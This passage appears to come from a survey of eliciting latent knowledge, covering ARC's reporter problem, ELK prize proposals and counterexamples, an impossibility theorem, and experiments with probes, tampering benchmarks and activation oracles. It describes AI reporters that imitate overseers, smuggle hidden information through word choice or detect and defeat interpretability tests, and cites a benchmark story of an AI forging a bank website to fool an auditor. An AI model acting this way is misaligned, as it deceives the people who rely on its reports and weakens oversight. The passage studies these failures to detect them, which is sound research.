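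Another proposal uses the order in which the predictor works things out. The predictor computes its forecast of the video last, and a human simulator needs that forecast, so developers could penalise a reporter for reading variables that take a lot of computation to reach. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips hours later. A translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, while a simulator also needs the predictor to work out whether the screen will rip.

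This fails when the predictor can tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true. For example, a contractor might coat the dam in March with a material that hides any crack. The predictor can then tell that inspectors will call the dam safe in December, but it can't yet tell whether the wall will have weakened by then. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either the truth or people's belief will answer "safe".

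A direct translator is also specific to one predictor. It might detect the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce gibberish with any other predictor. A human simulator works with every predictor that represents the video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers.

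A simulator can avoid this penalty by including a description of the intended predictor, comparing the actual predictor with it, and giving nonsensical answers when they differ. This adds little complexity to the simulator if the predictor is easy to describe. A model of physics, for example, can be easy to describe but very hard to translate, because it can contain a vast number of atoms that all follow a few short laws.

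Finally, people could compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose two almost identical videos both involve tampering, but a reflection reveals it in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only where the reflection appears is probably imitating people. Engineers who know that cracks take years to form would also be suspicious of a reporter that calls a dam's wall weak only once cracks are visible.

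The reporter might still give answers that are false but consistent, for example by describing walls that always weaken suddenly, just before they crack. Christiano and colleagues suspect such answers always exist, because otherwise consistency alone would reveal the truth. They also think a reporter could sometimes produce them with less computation than translation takes, since the checks depend mainly on what people know. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may still give translation a large advantage.

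### The ELK prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new training strategies. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. A proposal could win by overcoming the counterexamples the judges had already listed, but the judges still found a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

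One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator's answers change only with the observations. But a reporter can use that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that people would consider possible. For the dam, it would answer "unsafe" for about 1% of the internal states with normal gauges, regardless of the wall's actual condition. Its answers would vary with the internal state, but their average over all the AI's states would still be about 0.019.

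The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. Untruthful answers could still help if the reporter hid information in its choice of words. If developers limited it to "yes" and "no" and required its answers to be consistent with one another, it could hide the information in answers to questions that the observations leave open, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Developers can leave out plainly irrelevant questions, but they have to ask about tampering, which the observations often leave open too. A reporter might answer those questions in whatever way conveyed the most information.

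Another prizewinning proposal was to require continuity. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera before each theft, taking one second the first time and half as long each time after that. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames of the video and nobody can see it happen. A human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same, so a penalty on sudden changes would count against it. However, the penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the natural choice is the change in the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding the word "not" is a small internal change that reverses a fact, so an honest translator's answers would also change suddenly and be penalized.

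Several people proposed detecting human simulators by looking inside them for anything resembling a model of human behaviour. This would fail if training produced a scrambled simulator that computed the same answers in an unrecognisable way. The scrambled simulator would be more complicated than an ordinary one but might still be simpler than a translator.

The contest also produced a proposal for testing a reporter through cause and effect. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the answer to one question from "no" to "yes", rerun the rest of the predictor's computation, and check whether the other answers change sensibly. For example, if they switched the answer to "Is the wall weak?" to "yes", the predicted chance of leaks should rise. A dishonest reporter could defeat the test by checking one small part of the predictor for signs of interference.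 If it found any, it would work out the supposed fact from the change and answer as a person would if asked to imagine that fact.

More practical proposals had similar limits. Developers could train the reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful inspectors and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. But it might extrapolate only to an inspector somewhat more careful than any in the data, who would still miss some hidden faults. Developers could also train it on simulated dams whose condition they know exactly. The Alignment Research Center doubted that anyone could build simulations realistic and varied enough, and a reporter that translated honestly in a simulation might not do so for real dams.

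### An impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues proved formally that the two reporters tie. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra variables for an agent's decisions and reward. The agent observes some of the variables, gets a question about one variable, and answers with a value for it. An evaluator makes its best guess from what it can see, and the agent earns one point if its answer matches that guess. The reward can depend only on things the developers observe.

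Friedl and colleagues define an answer as honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. A robustly capable agent is one that earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration. They say "evaluation simulator" instead of "human simulator" because the evaluator may be an automatic procedure.

An evaluator's mistake is learnable if the agent can predict it from what it observes. By Theorem 5.1, if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it gives the answer that the evaluator will probably give. Suppose an agent can infer from its data that a wall is weak with probability 0.8 and that inspectors will call it sound with probability 0.9. The honest answer, "weak", scores 0.1 points on average, while "sound" scores 0.9. Random mistakes do less harm because the agent can't predict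 them. If inspectors misread one gauge in twenty for no discernible reason, the agent's best guess about their verdict is usually still its best guess about the wall.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who never errs in training but would err in some other situation. For example, an engineer might correctly label every piece of code in the training set but miss a carefully hidden bug. An honest agent, which says what is true, and an evaluation simulator, which says what the engineer will conclude, would give the same answers and get the same reward in training, but their answers would differ when somebody hides a bug. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of the honest agent.

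This argument depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training could return either one. It follows almost directly from this definition that developers can't be certain of getting the honest agent. The theorem doesn't show that the dishonest agent is likely, and it doesn't apply to a strategy that reliably prefers honest agents for some reason other than their training answers. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered were meant to create such a preference. The theorem is most useful as a reply to anyone who thinks that perfect labels alone would be enough.

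The definition of honesty also fits risk estimates poorly. Under it, the honest answer about the owner's dam is "not weak", but the owner needs the estimate of 0.07. Asking for probabilities instead seems to produce the same tie between the two reporters. If the training set contains only dams that engineers will drill, and drilling is reliable, the probability that a wall is weak equals the probability that the engineers will conclude that it is. Both reporters then give the same number for every training dam, and their numbers differ only for dams that nobody will drill.

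Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the developers share one set of variables, so their proof doesn't address ontology mismatch. The result still matters for mismatched models, because a strategy meant to work for any pair of models must also work when their variables match. With shared variables, honest reporting is easy to specify, since the reporter only has to look up the variable it is asked about. Even a modest penalty on complexity could then favour honesty over imitation. Mismatch removes that advantage, because the map c may be more complicated than a model of the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues also ask what an honest answer would be when a variable in the question corresponds to nothing in the AI's model.

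### False translations that fit the answers

A reporter can also be wrong without imitating anyone. Training looks for a dictionary between human words and the predictor's internal states under which the training answers are true. There may be many such dictionaries, so training can find a wrong one.

Suppose the training answers show only that a sound dam is safe and a dam with visible cracks is unsafe. A dictionary can then label hidden weakness and silting each as safe or unsafe, and all four combinations fit the training answers perfectly.

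| Hidden weakness counts as | Silting counts as | Reported probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.01 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.04 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.07 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.10 |

The figures 0.07 and 0.10 match the two things the owner might mean, while 0.01 and 0.04 come from mistranslations. No reporter in the table predicts what people will believe, so a penalty on human simulators would not rule out the two that mistranslate. If the predictor had 1,000 states and the training answers covered 900 of them, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign yes or no to the other 100.

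An extreme form of this problem appears in logic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes all of them true. A large network can be interpreted in many ways, so a reporter could in principle find an interpretation that makes the training answers true but has nothing to do with what the predictor represents. For example, "diamond" might refer to the network's representation of eggs, as long as the answers still came out right.

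Asking more questions and preferring simple dictionaries both help, because accidental matches between diamonds and eggs tend to fail when there are enough questions. For the dam, a simple dictionary would probably treat all weak walls alike. But "unsafe means visibly cracked" is also simple, and excluding it would require training answers about hidden weakness.

Another suggestion is to train the reporter on the judgements of specialists who study what the parts of a network do, instead of on facts about diamonds and dams. These specialists could start while the predictor is small and record how each internal concept arises, so that they don't have to decipher the finished network from scratch. This training would reward the reporter for attending to the network's structure, which ordinary question-and-answer training doesn't do. But the reporter would also learn the specialists' errors,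 and their methods would have to improve a great deal before they could label a large network reliably.

### Honest translation by default

Ordinary training might produce a direct translator without any of these techniques. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor must already represent what is happening, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that into words. Machine learning systems also often generalise well to cases outside their training data, presumably because the world is regular enough for simple rules to keep working.

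However, that record is weak evidence about reporters, because people have mostly observed good generalisation on tasks where they could check the results, and on those tasks a human simulator also gives the right answers. Stronger evidence would come from a test in which the experimenters know the truth but the people whose answers trained the reporter would have got it wrong.

A related hope is that a system that becomes honest early in training will stay honest. Some entrants in the ELK contest proposed training a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and changing the reporter only slightly from one to the next. The first predictor would be so simple that translation would be the easiest way for its reporter to answer. For each later predictor, adjusting the translator slightly should be easier than replacing it with a reporter that imitates people.

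A predictor may acquire a completely new way of modelling the world, which makes it harder to train an honest reporter. The predictor could start with the dam's four conditions, then add a detailed simulation of the concrete and average the two forecasts, giving the simulation very little weight at first. Even then, an honest reporter needs a second dictionary to translate the simulation, and imitating people may be easier for that part. The Alignment Research Center expects this to produce mixed reporters, which translate some of the predictor's knowledge and imitate people about the rest. The owner would find such a reporter hard to detect, because it could pass every test on familiar hazards and imitate people only about hazards the predictor had learned to model in the new way.

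### ARC's work since 2021

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

By November 2022, the Alignment Research Center had turned to a narrower task. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an attempt to distinguish cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it forecasts that someone will tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only appears to stay. Applied to the dam, such a detector might warn the owner that the gauges would read normal for an unusual reason. This warning would be a good reason to drill, but it would not give the probability that the wall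 is weak.

The Alignment Research Center also released a paper on how to formalise the presumption of independence, roughly the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection between them. The organisation described this as an open problem central to its approach to ELK at the time. According to Longterm Wiki, an overview of the organisation's research lists ELK as one of two central subproblems.

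The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes more recent work that aims to estimate a network's average output more efficiently than random sampling. Good estimates could help with events too rare to turn up in a thousand samples, but someone would still have to find the output that corresponds to "unsafe".

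## Testing a reporter where the truth is known

A direct translator and a human simulator give different answers only in cases that people get wrong. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to know the truth in those cases while the overseer, whose judgements train the reporter, does not. Researchers usually take questions they can settle, such as sums, and create the overseer's ignorance artificially by withholding some of the answers or writing a rule that makes a simulated overseer err. They then train the reporter only on cases the overseer gets right, and check whether its answers to the rest match the truth or the overseer's judgements.

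### Scoring against human labels

Comparing a reporter's probabilities with people's labels is much easier, but it can reward the wrong reporter. Suppose inspectors look at the dam at the end of the year and label it unsafe only if they see cracks, which happens in 1 case in 100. The expected squared error of a reported probability x is then (x − 0.01)² + 0.0099. If engineers instead drill into the wall and find it weak in 7 cases in 100, the expected squared error is (x − 0.07)² + 0.0651.

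| Reported probability | Expected squared error against inspectors' labels | Expected squared error against drilling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0687 |
| 0.019 (human simulator) | 0.0100 | 0.0677 |
| 0.07 (direct translator) | 0.0135 | 0.0651 |

The human simulator scores better than the direct translator on the inspectors' labels but worse when dams are checked by drilling. A calibration check against the labels is misleading in the same way. Among dams for which the translator reports a 7% risk, inspectors call only 1% unsafe, so the translator looks seven times too pessimistic. If a developer adjusted its figures to match the labels, a faithful reporter would become one that predicts visible cracks. Collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident in the mistaken adjustment.

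Drilling ranks the translator and the simulator correctly, but only after many dams. If every dam had the same 7% risk, the owner would need results from about 400 drilled dams before the translator's lead over the simulator was twice its standard error. To get by with fewer results, experiments often use questions on which true and false answers are about equally common, but this makes the tests less like a search for rare hazards.

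### Truth or the model's own answer

In an early test of this kind, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a total only if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. On questions about capitals, it picks the largest city in the region. The researchers produced 96 such models from 12 sets of questions and eight base models with up to 12 billion parameters.

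They then trained probes on the models' activations for prompts with Alice's name. A probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, because the two are the same for Alice. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts shows which it learned. In the most demanding test, they trained the probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

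The score was the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On Bob's hard questions, probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average. Probes trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best method scored 0.79 without training on any hard question or any of Bob's prompts, closing about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it closed 89%.

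Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe came close to its best performance on Alice's questions. An owner could apply that rule without knowing the truth about the cases that matter, but only an experiment where the truth is known can show whether the rule works.

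They also tested a method that needs almost no labels. It looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to about one. The method closed 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions but only 15% when fitted to all the questions, including Bob's, so coherence alone is again not enough to identify the truth.

The researchers also tried anomaly detection, a narrower task from the Alignment Research Center. They recorded the typical pattern of probe outputs across layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on new questions departed from it. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behaviour.

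These results are encouraging for honesty, but the conditions were favourable. The training that taught each model Bob's mistakes also taught it the correct answers to the same kinds of question, and a single name determined which it gave. In ordinary models, a probe and an answer may differ without any dishonesty. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) compared the two across several models and found that they disagreed mostly where one or the other was uncertain. If a probe gives the dam a 30% risk and the model states 10%, the owner shouldn't conclude that the model is concealing something it is sure of.

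### Tampered measurements

Bob's mistakes are in answers, but in the SmartVault the instruments themselves can mislead the owner. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets around this problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. In one, a short program creates a vault containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three measurements give the vault's maximum shine, maximum hardness and printed description.

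In one example, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector has rewritten the vault's code so that it always reports a diamond's shine and prints the word "Diamond". All three measurements look right even though the diamond is gone. The researchers call this a fake positive. They call it a real positive when the measurements look right and the diamond is still there.

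The method under test gets a trusted set of simple programs, on which the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted set, on which they sometimes don't. It doesn't get the true labels for the untrusted set. It has to turn a base model that has already learned to predict the measurements into a classifier that ranks real positives above fake ones.

One of the better techniques uses failed tampering. If the hardness reading is right for a diamond but the shine reading is not, somebody may have tried to fake the diamond and missed a measurement. The researchers trained a probe to recognise these inconsistencies, hoping it would also detect tampering that faked every measurement. On the diamond programs, this and three other techniques beat simple baselines.

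Results were weaker on a collection of stories about an AI with a profit target. In some of them, the AI plans to forge a bank's website to fool the auditor. A probe trained on the true labels separated real from fake profits almost perfectly, and no other technique did nearly as well. Probes trained on the trusted stories alone even ranked fake profits above real ones. Because the events never happened, the true labels were themselves judgements by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model.

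In the most realistic collection, the task is to judge whether a computer program that passes its tests is correct. For instance, a function that should add two numbers might double the first one, which passes if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. None of the techniques made much progress on this task. Roger and colleagues partly blame its difficulty, since even the models trained on true labels did poorly.

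The dam's hidden weakness resembles the faulty function more than the stolen diamond. Nobody has tampered with the gauges, and their readings are all consistent with a sound wall. A probe for inconsistent readings could help only if some weak walls disturb one gauge and not the others, and if the model represents those walls similarly to the weak walls that no gauge detects.

### Salient concepts and rare hazards

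Good results on standard question sets may also be partly due to how researchers chose them. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels for the task, or labels only for much easier questions. They built test sets with features they expected to cause trouble in practice, and no method did well on every set.

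A method may find the wrong concept. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and tested how well various methods could identify the correct one. When they added a line to each problem in which a professor endorsed a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense lowered it by less than 2.

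A test with political statements is more informative for anyone who needs a translation. Each statement had one label for whether it was factually correct and another for whether it leaned left or right, and the two labels were uncorrelated. Every method's answers tracked political leaning when the prompt was about political leaning, and nearly every method's answers still did when the prompt was about factual correctness, with the only exceptions being methods that combined many probes.

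That is a mistranslation, because the answer depends on a different concept from the one the question names. It doesn't resemble imitating a person, and a check limited to questions about political leaning would have missed it. Similarly, a reporter asked whether a dam is "unsafe" might answer based on its age, if age stands out more in the model's activations than the strength of the wall does.

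Rare events cause a separate problem. The researchers took sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmful program, and trained the methods on collections in which 99% or all of the sequences were safe. Only one method then separated safe from malicious sequences with an AUROC above 0.75. It was a probe that had learned only from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but 0.67 with the 8-billion version.

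Comparing numbers is surprisingly good preparation for spotting malicious code. The result suggests that the larger model has a fairly general representation of truth that a probe can find from easy examples. But someone needed the true labels to discover that this probe was the good one. An owner with a hundred sound dams and no weak ones that had been drilled could not make that choice.

### Questions with no definite answer

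Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics with claims that have no objective answer, such as opinions on how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low and the political claims in between. The political claims resemble the case of the silted dam when nobody has decided whether silt counts as unsafe.

They measured success with a quantity called relative confidence. Let G be the scores for mathematics and P the scores for political claims, with means μ_G and μ_P. Relative confidence is

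½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

If mathematics scores are +1 or −1 equally often and every political claim scores 0, this value is 1. If political claims also score +1 or −1 equally often, it is 0.5. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 0.6 on Llama 3.1 70B, although some ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. When the two means are equal, a value below 0.6 implies that the political scores have at least 82% of the spread of the mathematics scores.

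However, the measure mixes two faults. Suppose the mathematics scores are as before and every political claim scores 2. The method doesn't treat any political claim as truer than another, yet its relative confidence is only 0.33, because it has separated the two subjects instead of separating true claims from false ones. One of the probes did something like this. The researchers acknowledge that their mixture was unrealistic and that some methods sorted the examples by source.

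A probe trained with correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for each political claim did well, so the activations contain enough information to tell the cases apart. But the probe may have learned only to recognise politics, which would not help with a borderline dam. Even if a reporter scored perfectly on this test, an output near 0.5 could mean either that the model is unsure whether the wall is weak or that the question has no settled answer, and the owner would respond differently to each. A better test would require the reporter to give a separate answer for "not defined".

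### Answering for a better judge

If no available judge is good enough, developers could teach a model how judges differ and then have it answer as it would for a better judge. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried this approach in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* by adding a description of the judge to each training example and changing the description after training. The approach resembles the proposal in the ELK contest to train on increasingly careful inspectors.

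In their arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-7B saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. The prompt included the judge's suggestibility, s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and wrongly endorsing it earned s points. In the test, the prompt described a judge with no suggestibility.

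| Training | Problems on which the model endorsed a wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the judge | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The runs behind the averages in the last row differed widely. In six of the nine runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to respond strongly to them, and in the other three it remained about as ready to agree with users as the original model.

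The reward also makes this test easier than it may seem. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than endorsing it, so part of the training had rewarded the behaviour that the new description of a perfectly strict judge called for. The dam's owner would need the model to extrapolate from inspectors who all miss hidden weakness to one who doesn't, and no reward in training would have favoured the answer that inspector would give.

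Harris and colleagues ran a second experiment on news articles with known political slants. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on labelled articles, then had it write under the label "unbiased". An automatic grader rated 64.8% of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 82.0% for the original model, which had not trained on slanted articles. The labels reduced the damage from slanted data but did not eliminate it, and the test has no known truth beyond the grader's opinion. Both experiments trained what a model writes, so they did not test a reporter that reads another model's internal state.

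### Activation oracles

An activation oracle comes closer to the reporter of the original ELK problem. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained these oracles on about a million examples. The training tasks included answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the point the activations came from.

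They tested the oracles on models that they or other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, each of 20 versions of Gemma hinted at a particular word but never wrote it. The experimenter knew the word, and the oracle had to find it from the activations. It succeeded 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, the model followed instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, against 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

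An oracle can also answer correctly for the wrong reason. It may reconstruct the text that the model was reading and answer from that, a problem known as text inversion. If the model is processing an inspection report on the dam, such an oracle would in effect recover the report and judge the wall as any reader would. This makes it very close to a human simulator, though the reader it imitates may be better informed than a person.

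Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as each person's favourite food, and then gave them prompts containing only a name, so that the oracles couldn't find the answer in the text. Oracles for openly available models answered about 14% of questions correctly, up from about 5% before training. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Some of the failures may come from the models themselves, which correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about these people when asked directly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

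Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, designed training data to discourage text inversion. A language model split another model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle received activations from the first half only. Together with other changes, this raised its score on a new set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The changes also made the answers less vague and reduced invented details, but the researchers describe the gain in capability as marginal.

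They also found that oracles built on Qwen models often answered "no" whatever the question. On a test for whether a model was flattering its user, this gave an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the difference between the oracle's internal scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. An owner who wants probabilities from such an oracle might be able to use these scores to rank a hundred dams by risk, even if its answer about each dam is useless.

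Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that their oracles often guess without expressing uncertainty. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this on the secret-word game, using four oracles, 20 words and 6,000 trials for each combination of oracle and method. The oracles were right in 17–65% of the trials. Asking an oracle for its confidence as a number gave no useful information. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one. That oracle's average confidence was higher when it was wrong than when it was right.

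Other ways of measuring confidence worked better. When the oracle answered freely, the best-calibrated measure was the share of 20 repeated answers that agreed. In the example with "blue", this gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Bauer and colleagues used agreement to filter answers. In their version of the game, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained, and the oracle was right in 94.3% of those.

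Torrielli and colleagues found that when an auditor can list all the possible answers, it is best to have the oracle score each one directly. This improved accuracy with every oracle, partly because the oracle could no longer choose a general word such as "secret" instead of the hidden word. The dam's owner could do the same with "sound", "weak", "cracked" and "silted". But if the list omits the actual hazard, the oracle will have to choose a wrong entry.

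Even a perfectly calibrated oracle might not give the owner the number they want. A confidence of 75% in "blue" is the chance that the oracle has read the secret correctly, but the owner wants the probability that the predictor assigns to the wall being weak. An oracle could be 90% sure that the predictor's estimate is 7%, and reporting "90%" would badly mislead the owner. None of these experiments asked an oracle to recover a probability that another model had assigned to an uncertain event.

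### Varying the gap between ontologies

In nearly all of these tests, the model and the experimenter share the concept in the question, such as a sum, a capital city, a diamond in a list or a secret word. The reporter only has to state what the model already represents in those terms, so the tests examine honesty more than translation. The tests with political statements come closest to testing translation, because the methods picked out the wrong concept, but both concepts were human ones. The AlphaZero studies found concepts that people lacked, but nobody trained a reporter to translate them into an answer about risk.

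None of the experiments described here varies the distance between the two ontologies. Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered more of the truth in more capable models. But changing a model's size changes both its knowledge and its ontology, and over that range, a more capable language model probably represents human concepts more clearly. The trend may therefore be weak evidence about a predictor whose concepts have moved away from ours.

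An experiment on translation would have to keep the knowledge fixed and change only the ontology. Researchers could simulate many dams with walls made of small blocks, and define a wall as weak if a chain of weak blocks runs from one face to the other. One predictor would work with the four familiar conditions, another with a hundred blocks and a third with ten thousand. Every version would have the same probability for each condition, the same gauges and the same inspectors' labels. A human simulator would then be equally easy to learn in each version, while the translation map c would become harder to learn as the number of blocks grew.

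They would also have to make sure each predictor represents hidden weakness, for example by training it to forecast the results of drilling. They could check this by training a separate reporter on true labels for every condition. If even that reporter failed, the predictor might lack the information, and the test would not measure honesty. They would train the reporter under test only on dams that the inspectors judge correctly, and then ask it about the others.

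The answers should be probabilities, and the researchers should compare them with the predictor's own estimate as well as with the state of the wall. Otherwise they could mistake a faithful report of a bad forecast for a bad translation. A hand-built predictor would make this comparison exact, because its states and their probabilities are known. A trained network would be more realistic, but the researchers would be less sure what its internal estimate was.

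For the original dam, a report near 0.07 would suggest translation, 0.019 would suggest imitation of the inspectors, and 0.01 would suggest a false dictionary in which "weak" means "visibly cracked". These numbers are too close together to distinguish these explanations using one dam. After the survey that raised the probability of hidden weakness to 0.36, however, only the translator's report would change, to 0.37. If reports fell from 0.37 towards 0.019 as the number of blocks grew, that would be direct evidence that a wider gap favours imitation.

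Blocks of concrete are still an easy case, because the AI only works at a lower physical level. It is harder to create a tangled mismatch between the AI's variables and human categories, since the experimenter has to know the correct map between them. Researchers might start with a readable predictor and scramble its variables with a function that only they can undo, so that no single variable means anything to a person. Adding more layers of scrambling would move the variables further from human categories without changing any of the predictor's estimates.

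## Checking the model's risk estimates against one another

All of these tests need someone who knows the truth. The owner of a dam that nobody has drilled does not know it, and neither does someone asking about a disaster that has never happened. They can still ask an AI several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. The model's own estimate of an event is a sum over the model's states, so these estimates together always obey the rules of probability. If the AI's answers break those rules, at least one of them is not the model's own estimate.

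### Four checks that need no outcome

| Check | Rule | Dam example |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | P(E) + P(not E) = 1 | Weak wall 0.07, wall not weak 0.93 |
| A partition (events that exclude one another and cover every possibility) | P(E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) = 1 | 0.90 + 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 1 |
| A part and the whole | P(A) ≤ P(A or B), and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B exclude each other | Hidden weakness 0.06 + visible cracks 0.01 = weak wall 0.07 |
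| Law of total probability | P(X) = the sum of P(z) × P(X given z) over a partition into conditions z | Flood downstream 0.038 (worked out below) |

For the last check, let X be the event that the houses downstream flood next year. Suppose the AI gives X a probability of 1% if the dam is sound, 20% if the wall has a hidden weakness, 50% if it has visible cracks and 40% if the reservoir has silted up. Then P(X) = 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.50 + 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.038. If the AI answers "8%" when the owner asks about the flood directly, the owner can tell that its answers are inconsistent without waiting to see whether a flood happens.

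### Descriptions that change a probability

People break some of these rules systematically. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by supposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but people tend to judge it more likely when they read the longer description. Listing kinds of accident brings to mind evidence that people overlook when they read the short description.

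In the theory, each description has a level of support, s, and people judge the probability of A as opposed to B to be s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]. The judgements of A against B and of B against A therefore add up to 1. With three or more possibilities, the total tends to exceed 1. Suppose a leak has three equally plausible causes, each with a support of 1. When someone judges the first cause, the alternative is "some other cause", which might have a support of only 1.5 instead of 2 because nobody has listed the other two. The judged probability is then 1/2.5, or 0.4. If the other two causes are judged the same way, the three judgements add up to 1.2.

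Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirm both predictions, although the prediction about pairs has exceptions. Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the probabilities people give to two complementary possibilities can also sum to more or less than 100%.

A list of hazards could therefore raise someone's estimate of the risk without giving them any new information about the dam. An AI trained on human writing might have the same tendency. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two systems for it, using 160 short texts that each had three possible labels, only one of them correct. For 100 of the texts, the labels were that a premise establishes a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The researchers asked ten questions about each text, each in a separate request. For each label, they asked whether it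 applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which label was right.

One system, Jev from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, a newer Qwen model, and the researchers used the probability that it would begin its answer with "yes".

| Measure | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of P(label) + P(not label) from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
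| Average sum of the three labels' probabilities | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Checks in which a part exceeded the whole by more than 0.05 | 8.4% | 14.5% |

Noise does not explain Jev's result in the first row, because repeating identical requests would produce an average distance of only about 0.013. Jev's three probabilities added up to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Together with its fairly good results on pairs, this resembles the human pattern. But both systems gave the longer description "one of the other two labels" a lower probability than "not this label", the reverse of what support theory predicts. Qwen's total of 0.71 is also the opposite of the human pattern. In 196 of 480 pairs, it leaned towards "no" for both a statement and its negation. When Qwen stated its probabilities as numbers, its average distance fell to 0.122, so some of the incoherence came from the choice of output.

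If an owner asked Jev about several hazards one at a time and added up the answers, the total would probably be too high, while a total from Qwen's "yes" probabilities would probably be too low. Support theory gives good reason to distrust sums over long lists, but it doesn't reliably predict the direction of an AI's error.

### Measuring the inconsistency

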